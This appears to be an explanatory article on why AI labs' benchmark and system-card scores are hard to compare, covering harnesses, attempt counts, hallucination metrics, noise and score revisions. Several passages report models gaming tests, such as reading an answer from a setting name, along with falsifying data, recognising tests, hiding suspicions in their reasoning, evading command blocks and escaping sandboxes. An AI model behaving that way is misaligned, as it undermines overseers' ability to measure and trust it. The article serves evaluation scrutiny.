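| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

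ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter result matters more to a customer who will use those features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with labels.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had run Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use. The technology site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. With the standard harness for both models,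 Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, 99.9% against 30.2%, is much less informative. According to TNW, Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia. Each model can apparently come close to a perfect score with enough help, so the gap mostly reflects how much help each one had.

Prompts can have a similar but smaller effect. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code and few unnecessary files, similar to the one in its Codex coding product. OpenAI disclosed this and wrote that it hadn't optimised the prompt for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, so even a small benefit from the message could account for Astra's lead.

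### The scores that changed around Astra's launch

OpenAI planned to publish its launch post at 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026. It published the post shortly after that, withdrew it, and then republished it with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs the changes from archived copies. The last column below also draws on the later version of OpenAI's post.

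| Score | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, the same benchmark | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
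| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had already changed between the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and the published version. The draft gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort with the adapter. The published score is 99.9%, ARC Prize's figure for high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the best available run, since it states in the post that its scores are the maximum at any effort.

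OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". OpenAI first attributed the post's withdrawal to a bug in its publishing system, then to an internet outage, and finally to a reason it couldn't disclose but said was unrelated to the scores.

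Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical, telling Forlini that a company can rerun evaluations very quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also criticised Astra's system card for giving barely any details about the hallucination benchmark, not even how many items it contains. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a move from 4.2% to 2% and back is meaningful.

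Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates. He said the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what had changed in the assessment whenever they revised a score.

The revisions don't look like a simple attempt to inflate Astra's results. The HealthBench changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI removed most of the changes that favored Astra within days. But for a few hours, OpenAI's post showed Astra almost 20 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics, up from about 10 in the first version. Anyone who copied the table that evening has numbers that OpenAI no longer endorses.

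Sol's ExploitBench score shows that choosing the right number can be hard even with good intentions. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to the later version, OpenAI described the 5.5% as a side effect of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's score if 5.5% is used and a little over three times if 11.5% is used.

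OpenAI documented a later correction more clearly. On September 22, it revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card and gave the reason, a misconfiguration, in a dated change log.

### How many attempts does a model get?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies' testing practices in 2025. It found that in tests where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12. This means Anthropic counted a task as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded, while OpenAI allowed 12 attempts.

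Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success depends heavily on which lab's rule applies:

- With 12 attempts, it is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.
- With 30 attempts, it is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

The same model would look far more dangerous in Anthropic's report than in OpenAI's. But readers can't convert one lab's score into the other's by assuming the same chance of success on every task, because real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each task in half of the set and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 5%, but it would score only 36% with 12 attempts and 48% with 30.

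Astra's system card contains a real example of this problem. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. OpenAI reports 68.7% for four attempts, because Sol kept failing most of the tasks it failed on the first.

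Multiple attempts make sense in tests for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. A customer who wants a job done usually cares more about the first attempt. Reports that give both figures are useful to both kinds of reader. OpenAI gives both for SRE-Bench, where Astra scored 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% on four. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also gives both. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten at least once.

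The labs still have no common practice. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag test because recent models score too close to the maximum. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model got a perfect score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, with a single attempt per task. But according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results in that model's system card, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints. In a newer test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, Anthropic counts every trial, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 out of 250.

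OpenAI and Anthropic both now report a measure called "Cap%" on ExploitBench, but they calculate it differently. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards up to 16 "flags" per flaw for progress towards a working attack. OpenAI combines the flags from five attempts and gives full credit if any attempt takes complete control. Anthropic also runs five attempts but calculates Cap% from three of them, chosen at random. More attempts can only add flags, so OpenAI's method produces higher scores for the same model.

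Anthropic also reports Mythos 5.1's single-trial average, which was 11.8 of 16 flags (74%). Of all 410 runs, including those in which the harness prompted the model to keep trying, 54% ended in a full exploit. Astra's 100% can't be compared with either number. OpenAI suspects that Astra's score may be inflated because the model had probably seen old vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled from its training data.

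Time limits raise a similar problem. ExploitGym also tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Anthropic reports results for limits of two and six hours. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol, saying this would better show their full abilities. It added that both models work fast enough that the limit makes little difference. That may well be true, but readers can check it more easily when a lab also publishes the result with the limit.

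### What counts as a hallucination?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Labs and testing companies calculate hallucination rates differently, so a model can improve by one measure while getting worse by another.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI measures hallucinations on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its "response-level hallucination rate" is the share of answers that contain any error. OpenAI warns that this rate overstates errors in everyday use because it chose conversations where models tend to go wrong.

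Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, calculates its hallucination rate from a narrower set of questions, those that a model doesn't answer correctly. The rate is the share of these questions that the model answers wrongly, so it measures how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 20% as a share of all questions. By Artificial Analysis's definition, it is 67%, because the 20 wrong answers are divided by the 30 questions the model didn't answer correctly.

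| Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of all questions | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 67% |
| 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 80% |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |

The model in the second row makes far fewer errors than the one in the first, but its rate is higher by Artificial Analysis's definition because it usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. That rate is useful for judging whether a model will admit that it doesn't know, but the share of all questions answered wrongly matters more to someone who relies on every answer.

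This explains how two very different numbers for Astra could appear in the same week. OpenAI's launch post gave 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol, while TNW reported that Artificial Analysis's rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. Both show an improvement, but the 51% doesn't mean half of Astra's answers are false.

The 4.2% may measure how often a model falsely claims that it did something or can do it, rather than its factual knowledge. OpenAI listed the benchmark under alignment, and elsewhere in the post it reported that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is also about threefold, so the two results may come from the same test.

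Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's net score, which combines correct and incorrect answers, was slightly lower for Mythos 5.1, but the difference was within the margin of error. A headline could accurately describe this result as greater knowledge or as more hallucination.

### How much of a lead could be chance?

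Some of the tests in model reports are very short. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, which Reed and colleagues criticised for lacking an example question. A score of 60% on a test that short has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or 8.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 17 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. If two models each took a test of this length, their scores would need to differ by about 24 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

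Longer tests have smaller margins of error, but with 322 questions, the margin on Astra's virology score is still between five and six points. That is too wide to show a real difference between its 55.8% and Mythos 5.1's 58%, even without the problem of refusals.

A large difference in scores can be convincing even on a short test. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has only 22 challenges, which involve breaking out of the kinds of software that companies use to contain AI agents. Astra succeeded at ten of them and Sol at one. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap.

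These margins are calculated as if the questions were a sample from a much larger set the lab could have used. Repeating a test reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it doesn't add new questions. Anthropic's 250 Firefox trials cover 50 groups of crashes with five trials each, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new bug than 250 separate cases would be.

Variation between runs may explain part of the confusion over Astra's launch. The FrontierMath percentages OpenAI published roughly fit a test of 41 questions, on which Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% would be a difference of four answers. Variation between runs could produce a difference of that size, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, although ten points is well above the "few percentage points" of noise OpenAI described.

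Picking the best of several runs biases the score upward. Suppose a lab tries six equally good effort settings, and each score has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the six scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average, while a rival's score from a single run has no such bias.

Few launch tables show margins of error. An exception is Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, relayed Anthropic's standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 52.6%. If Astra's standard error is about the same, the margin of error on the difference is between 10 and 12.5 points, so Astra's 12-point lead is probably real but not certain.

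### How rivals' scores get into launch tables

A lab that announces a new model usually prints a table with its rivals' scores beside its own. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four launches from the first week of September and found that the tables combined scores from separate tests, though readers may assume that the lab tested all the models together.

Google said it took most scores for other companies' models from those companies and some from public leaderboards. Meta used scores from its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' publications. Anthropic generally uses published scores too, and runs some of the comparisons itself. OpenAI's table for Astra included the same three scores for Anthropic's models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, that Anthropic had published two days earlier.

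The results for Opus 5 show how far the tables can disagree about one model.

| Test | Scores for Claude Opus 5 | Known differences |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Anthropic and Google 75.4%, OpenAI 70.2%, Meta 68.3% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. OpenAI used official settings and only the tasks that work offline. |
| AutomationBench | Anthropic and OpenAI 26.9%, Meta 50.3% | Unclear. Marie suspects the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. |
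| Terminal-Bench-Science | Anthropic 29.0%, OpenAI 30.0% | Anthropic used its own setup. OpenAI's figure matches the public leaderboard. |

Google and Anthropic give the same OSWorld score, 75.4%, only because Google copied Anthropic's figure. A reader who saw the score in both places might mistake it for independent confirmation.

Marie argues that copying a rival's published result can be better than running the test again if the source is clear and the test conditions match, because a lab may not know how to get the best out of a rival's model. But labs treat their own models differently. A new model may get the latest harness, the highest effort and many rounds of tuning, while a rival's score comes from an older or less demanding run.

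A lab that reruns a test on a competitor's models can hold more conditions constant, but it also chooses how to score them. OpenAI ran Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. It also adjusted the scores for length, subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. This is reasonable because long answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria without being more useful. But the adjustment lowered Astra's score by 3.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 5.4, so a lab that omits it can't compare its results with OpenAI's.

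Safeguards can prevent a fair rerun. When Fable 5.1 refused a HealthBench question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5, so the score partly reflects Opus 5's performance. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, the 30.4% in the Fable 5.1 column is Mythos 5.1's score. Anthropic explains that blocked hacking requests to Fable 5.1 usually go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so an ordinary customer would get roughly that model's performance.

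Scores from an outside tester avoid some of these problems, because the tester has no model of its own to promote and can run every model in the same way. OpenAI's table includes a few such scores. One is from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Astra scored 61.2 on it, below Fable 5.1's 65.7, although the same post introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

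## Can one lab's reports be compared from release to release?

A lab should find it easier to compare its own models with each other than with a rival's, because it can run the old and new models through the same test at the same time. When a lab does this and publishes both scores in one card, the comparison is usually sound. Comparing scores taken from different cards is much riskier. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards that it hasn't included in the new table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest ones.

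### Which hacking tests lasted from card to card

Cybersecurity is an example of how quickly labs replace their tests. The Anthropic rows below cover the cards for Mythos Preview (April 2026), Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The OpenAI rows cover the change from GPT-5.6 (July 2026) to Astra (September 2026).

| Lab and test | What happened | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
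| Anthropic: Firefox 147 | In all three cards | Models write attacks on one version of the browser |
| Anthropic: CyberGym | In the April and June cards | Models reproduce known flaws in open-source software |
| Anthropic: Cybench | Dropped after April | Mythos Preview had a perfect score |
| Anthropic: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz | Added in June, kept in September | ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an attack |
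| Anthropic: ExploitGym | In the September card but not the June one | Only a complete attack counts |
| OpenAI: internal capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench | Dropped | Saturated |
| OpenAI: VulnLMP | Dropped | OpenAI prefers its new automated tests and expert-led trials |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench | Kept, with new scoring | Closer to the public leaderboard; scores rise slightly |
| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro | Kept, with a new grader | The public grader couldn't reliably trace the cause of a crash |
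| OpenAI: SRE-Bench | Added | Its programs are private, so models can't have seen them in training |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench with recent flaws | Added | The flaws became public after Astra's training data ends |
| OpenAI: Sandbox Bench | Added | Helps OpenAI decide which of its containment software to strengthen |

Firefox 147 is the longest series here, but Mythos 5.1's score is nearly perfect, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Astra gets the maximum score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

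OpenAI helpfully explains its changes, but some still leave a gap in the comparison. VulnLMP tested whether a model could build complete attacks on well-defended, widely used software. The security company MindFort, summarising the GPT-5.6 preview card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced no working attack of critical severity. Astra's result on the same test would have been useful, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for hacking.

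OpenAI instead had experts supervise Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts could step in for safety but not contribute ideas. Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. These trials are better evidence of Astra's abilities than a benchmark score would be, but OpenAI reports no result for Sol in the same trials, so readers can't use them to measure the improvement. Readers have to rely on outside testers for that comparison. One of them, Irregular, ran both models on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

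Anthropic's biology tests have lasted better. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ten tests for Claude Opus 4. At least four were still in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 a year later: expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a test of designing DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The creative biology and short computational biology tests no longer appeared in the risk section. Two new tests, developed with Dyno Therapeutics, covered the design of biological sequences.

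Google's reports allow a coarser comparison. Google DeepMind assessed how far Gemini 3 Pro could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks, and found that it had reached the alert threshold, an early-warning line, but not the critical level. Google reached the same verdict on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. A model could improve a great deal between the alert threshold and the critical level without any change in the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro is even harder to include in the comparison, because Google narrowed its definitions of critical levels in September 2025, between the two generations.

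### When a test runs out of room

A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its questions are ambiguous or have flawed answer keys. Astra scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, but OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation and is considering dropping it. OpenAI suspects that HealthBench, its test of health advice, also has a ceiling below 100%.

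A lab can lose information by keeping a saturated test as well as by dropping it. If two models score 97% and 98%, nobody can tell from the test whether their abilities are close or far apart. Labs usually address this by running the older model on the replacement test too. OpenAI did this with three new biology tests. On one, which involves predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and Sol 0.30.

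Labs drop some tests for other reasons. In one OpenAI test, a model had to pick the one protein design out of five that would bind to its target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that there was exactly one, but the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true", and some early versions of Astra worked out the answer from that. OpenAI published final scores of 0% for Astra and 7.6% for Sol, and then retired the test. OpenAI was clearly right to drop it, but the old scores still look like a decline to anyone who finds them without the explanation.

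Replacement tests can also favour the new model because of how the lab chose the questions. OpenAI builds some safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, since easy cases no longer reveal much. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of the failures are the same. On a new test made from the older model's 100 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 60%, although they are equally safe on the full set.

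OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test has this problem in a milder form. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and attacker models wrote the ones in this test to defeat earlier GPT models. In the "high risk" biology category, GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of them, Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores are expected for older models. Astra's gain is probably still real and large, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, and Astra also did better in a separate test where the attackers adapt to each reply. But Sol's score doesn't mean that it would refuse so few harmful biology requests in ordinary use.

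### What exactly did the lab test?

Most of the dangerous-capability results in the June card are for Mythos 5, although the public uses Fable 5. Anthropic chooses which version to test according to the context and labels the results. A chart of Mythos scores shows what the underlying model can do, which may be more than the public can do with Fable. Mythos's hacking scores could rise for years while Fable's stayed flat, as long as Fable passes hacking requests to an older model.

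Model labels are easy to get wrong. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for three benchmarks. For alignment, Anthropic measured misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and wrote in its launch post that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the model, but the filters could still change how the product behaves.

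Even the results for "Mythos 5" come from more than one version of the model. Human testers and the older automated biology tests used an early version that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals. The newer sequence-design tests used the finished model. Anthropic didn't compare the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

OpenAI may change a model after its launch. In August 2026, for example, it published a separate report on an updated GPT-5.6. OpenAI cautions in Astra's card that its figures for older models may describe later versions than the ones it first released. Reasoning effort also differs between reports. For the updated GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest effort, which most users get, and the capability tests at the highest. Many of the headline alignment results in Astra's card come from maximum effort.

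A lab's tests can change within weeks. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to Astra's card on September 22, it reran several alignment tests in slightly updated form. One test measures how often a model tries to get around a block after a second model stops it from running a risky command. The original card gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempts as 5%, and the appendix gives 7.3%. Astra made no attempts in either version, so OpenAI's main conclusion holds. But a future model that scores 6% would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by the first figure and better by the second.

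Sometimes a lab compares a new model with one it has already assessed instead of measuring it against a threshold. In July, Anthropic based part of its risk assessment of Claude Opus 5 on the fact that the model wasn't more capable overall than Fable 5. It had used the same kind of argument about automated AI research for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less capable than Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable way to show that a model is below a limit, but it doesn't add a new measurement to the series, so a chart of verdicts should mark these as inherited.

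Findings about a model's behaviour are riskier to carry over from an earlier release than findings about the limits of its abilities. In 2026, researchers tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 200 questions about truthfulness, bias, toxic language and excessive refusal. The average change in scores between one generation and the next was several times what chance would produce. The change was about as large when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model line, or compared only models of the same size.

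The researchers used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks, two of which were synthetic substitutes, so their figures can't be used to correct published scores. The study also didn't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT. It does support the modest conclusion that a developer should measure trust and safety scores again for each substantially new model.

### When models recognise a test

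Safety testing relies on a model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. This has become less certain, because models' written reasoning increasingly includes comments that a situation looks like a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour can fall without any improvement in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then 10% times the share of tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 3% of the tests in one release and 50% in the next, the measured rate falls from 9.7% to 5%. The lab could report that misbehaviour had almost halved when only the model's ability to spot tests had changed.

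OpenAI's results for Astra show how to check whether this matters. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor found 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. Sol showed awareness of being tested in 2.8% of the tasks and Astra in 9.6%. Under the simple assumption above, that rise would reduce the measured rate by only about 7%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown awareness in its reasoning, Astra still had 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

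That is decent evidence that Astra improved on this kind of work, but it depends on the models writing down their suspicions that they are being tested. Astra is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI instructed models to change their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. If a later card reports less awareness of tests, the model may have fewer suspicions or may just leave them out of its reasoning.

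Results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, are harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo didn't have access to Sol's reasoning, so it could compare Astra only with GPT-5.5, which showed awareness in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Readers therefore can't tell whether awareness of testing rose from Sol to Astra as misbehaviour fell. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

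Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, and often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out. For now, nobody can apply a standard correction to misbehaviour rates, because some tests may overstate them and others may understate them.

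Anthropic also checks whether models recognize that they are being tested without saying so. Its cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 report on patterns inside the model that are associated with being tested, and on what happens when researchers suppress them. This is a more direct check than reading the model's reasoning. But Anthropic introduced new and more detailed measurements with Mythos 5, so the awareness results are not fully comparable across releases either.

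### Public names for private measures

Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic maintains its own modified version and uses it to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed the name in the relevant section to distinguish its internal version from the public leaderboard. By June it was calling its version the "Anthropic ECI".

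An index's score depends on what goes into it, so a rise on Anthropic's version may not match the rise on Epoch's. Anthropic also puts considerable weight on its version. It gave two reasons for judging that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research, and one was that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Mythos 5 was above the historical trend on the Anthropic ECI, but by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took as evidence against a compounding acceleration. The public leaderboard uses a different index, so it can't be used to check this result directly.

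OpenAI also reuses a benchmark's name after changing the test, but marks the change more clearly. "MLE-Bench Revised" keeps the most informative problems from a machine learning benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024 and replaces others with competitions from 2025 and 2026. It scores each solution by its rank among strong reference solutions. In a chart, the word "Revised" is the only sign that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

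### What Simula found in Anthropic's cards

A team led by Michael Riegler at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined several of these problems in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The team compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open and verifiable the documents were, and did not test the models.

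The researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use. For a time, outsiders couldn't run either model at all, because Anthropic had shut both down for everyone to comply with a US government order that barred access by foreign nationals.

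The team's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The table shows the team's three examples beside the executive summary of Anthropic's card.

| Area | Simula's finding | Anthropic's executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise research tasks | Alignment is roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. The institute's result is absent |
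| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file) | The model and its safeguards block fewer attacks | Vulnerability is broadly comparable to the two earlier models, with the best result so far on one outside benchmark |
| Self-harm | The model handles these risks less well | There were "some regressions", which changes to Claude's standing instructions largely dealt with |

The criticism is strongest on safety research, because a large deterioration found by a government tester belongs in the summary. The sevenfold rise alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, though, since it could mean a change from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. The criticism is weaker on self-harm, because Anthropic plainly admits the regression there. Both accounts of prompt injection may be accurate. The card covers several tests, including a fixed outside benchmark and others in which attackers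 adapt, and a model can improve on some while getting worse on others. By highlighting the best result, Anthropic gave a more favourable impression than Simula did.

Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The contents pages of Anthropic's cards fit this finding, since they list a contamination section for Mythos Preview, with separate parts for three groups of benchmarks, but none for Mythos 5. Without this information, readers can't tell how much of a rise in scores might come from memorization.

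Anthropic seems less open than it used to be, but the team still rated it above OpenAI and Google on contamination disclosure and on the information it gives about how its models compare with others. The team found similar reproducibility problems at all three companies, and similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

The same thing happens among developers who release their models for download. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases for 24 kinds of information about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

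A developer's total score can stay the same from one release to the next even when what it discloses changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a line of fully open models, both scored 17 out of 24. OLMo 3 gained three items, including the hardware used, and lost three others, including the amount of computation in the final training run. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but gave only broader descriptions for later ones.

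Islam and Zaman counted information from an earlier release only if the developer stated that it still applied. Some of the losses they recorded may therefore be facts that were still true but that the developer didn't restate. This method is fair, because a reader who has only the later document wouldn't know whether those facts still held.

### Corrections after publication

A card can change after people have quoted it. Anthropic and OpenAI now put dated change logs at the front of their cards, and some of the entries affect comparisons over time.

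The most important example is a one-word correction to the Mythos 5 card. On June 25, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the card's summary from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. In September, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Anyone comparing an uncorrected copy of the June summary with the September card would see "low" in both and miss the increase.

Anthropic also corrected its description of how it graded BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. It had described a grading change that it hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests. The scores stayed the same, but readers who had relied on the original description would have compared them with the wrong results elsewhere.

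Some log entries record changes to the product. The first version of the Fable 5 card described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI systems, and said that they "will not be visible to the user". Simula criticised this as a covert measure. The hidden safeguards could also have spoiled outside tests, since a tester might have recorded a low score on AI engineering without knowing that the safeguards had caused it. According to the log, Anthropic changed the safeguards by June 11, so that Fable passes requests for such help to an Opus model. People who use Anthropic's apps now see a notice when this happens.

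A change log may not preserve the data that was removed. On September 9, OpenAI removed a chart from the section on how models reason about their graders, "to reduce confusion". OpenAI's log records the removal but doesn't preserve the numbers, so a researcher who needs them has to find an archived copy.

Google gives readers less information for comparing releases. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has a single "published/updated" line for both dates, and Google says it may add new evaluations from time to time. In a footnote to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google explains that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" is now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)" is a newer version. Someone who matched scores by name across two editions of that card could attribute one model's results to another.

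### Late and missing reports

Google had to add that footnote to its already late Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which was still missing about two weeks after the model's launch. A delay like this makes comparison harder even if the report eventually appears, because the developer may be updating the model by then, and the first version may never get a full set of results.

The leading labs' record looks better in 2026. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of the launch. Google has published a report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in addition to its model card. In April, Anthropic published a full card for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it had decided not to release generally.

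A card published on launch day can still come out well after a lab starts using the model internally. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before its card was published. Anthropic thought the risks of internal use were serious enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review first. Anyone who uses the cards' publication dates to track when capabilities rose will place the rise at least six weeks too late.

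Some models now appear only in another model's report. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are in an appendix to Astra's card, so anyone counting cards would miss both. OpenAI skipped its Critical-level biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower level. Luna therefore has no Critical-level biology results to compare with those of other releases.

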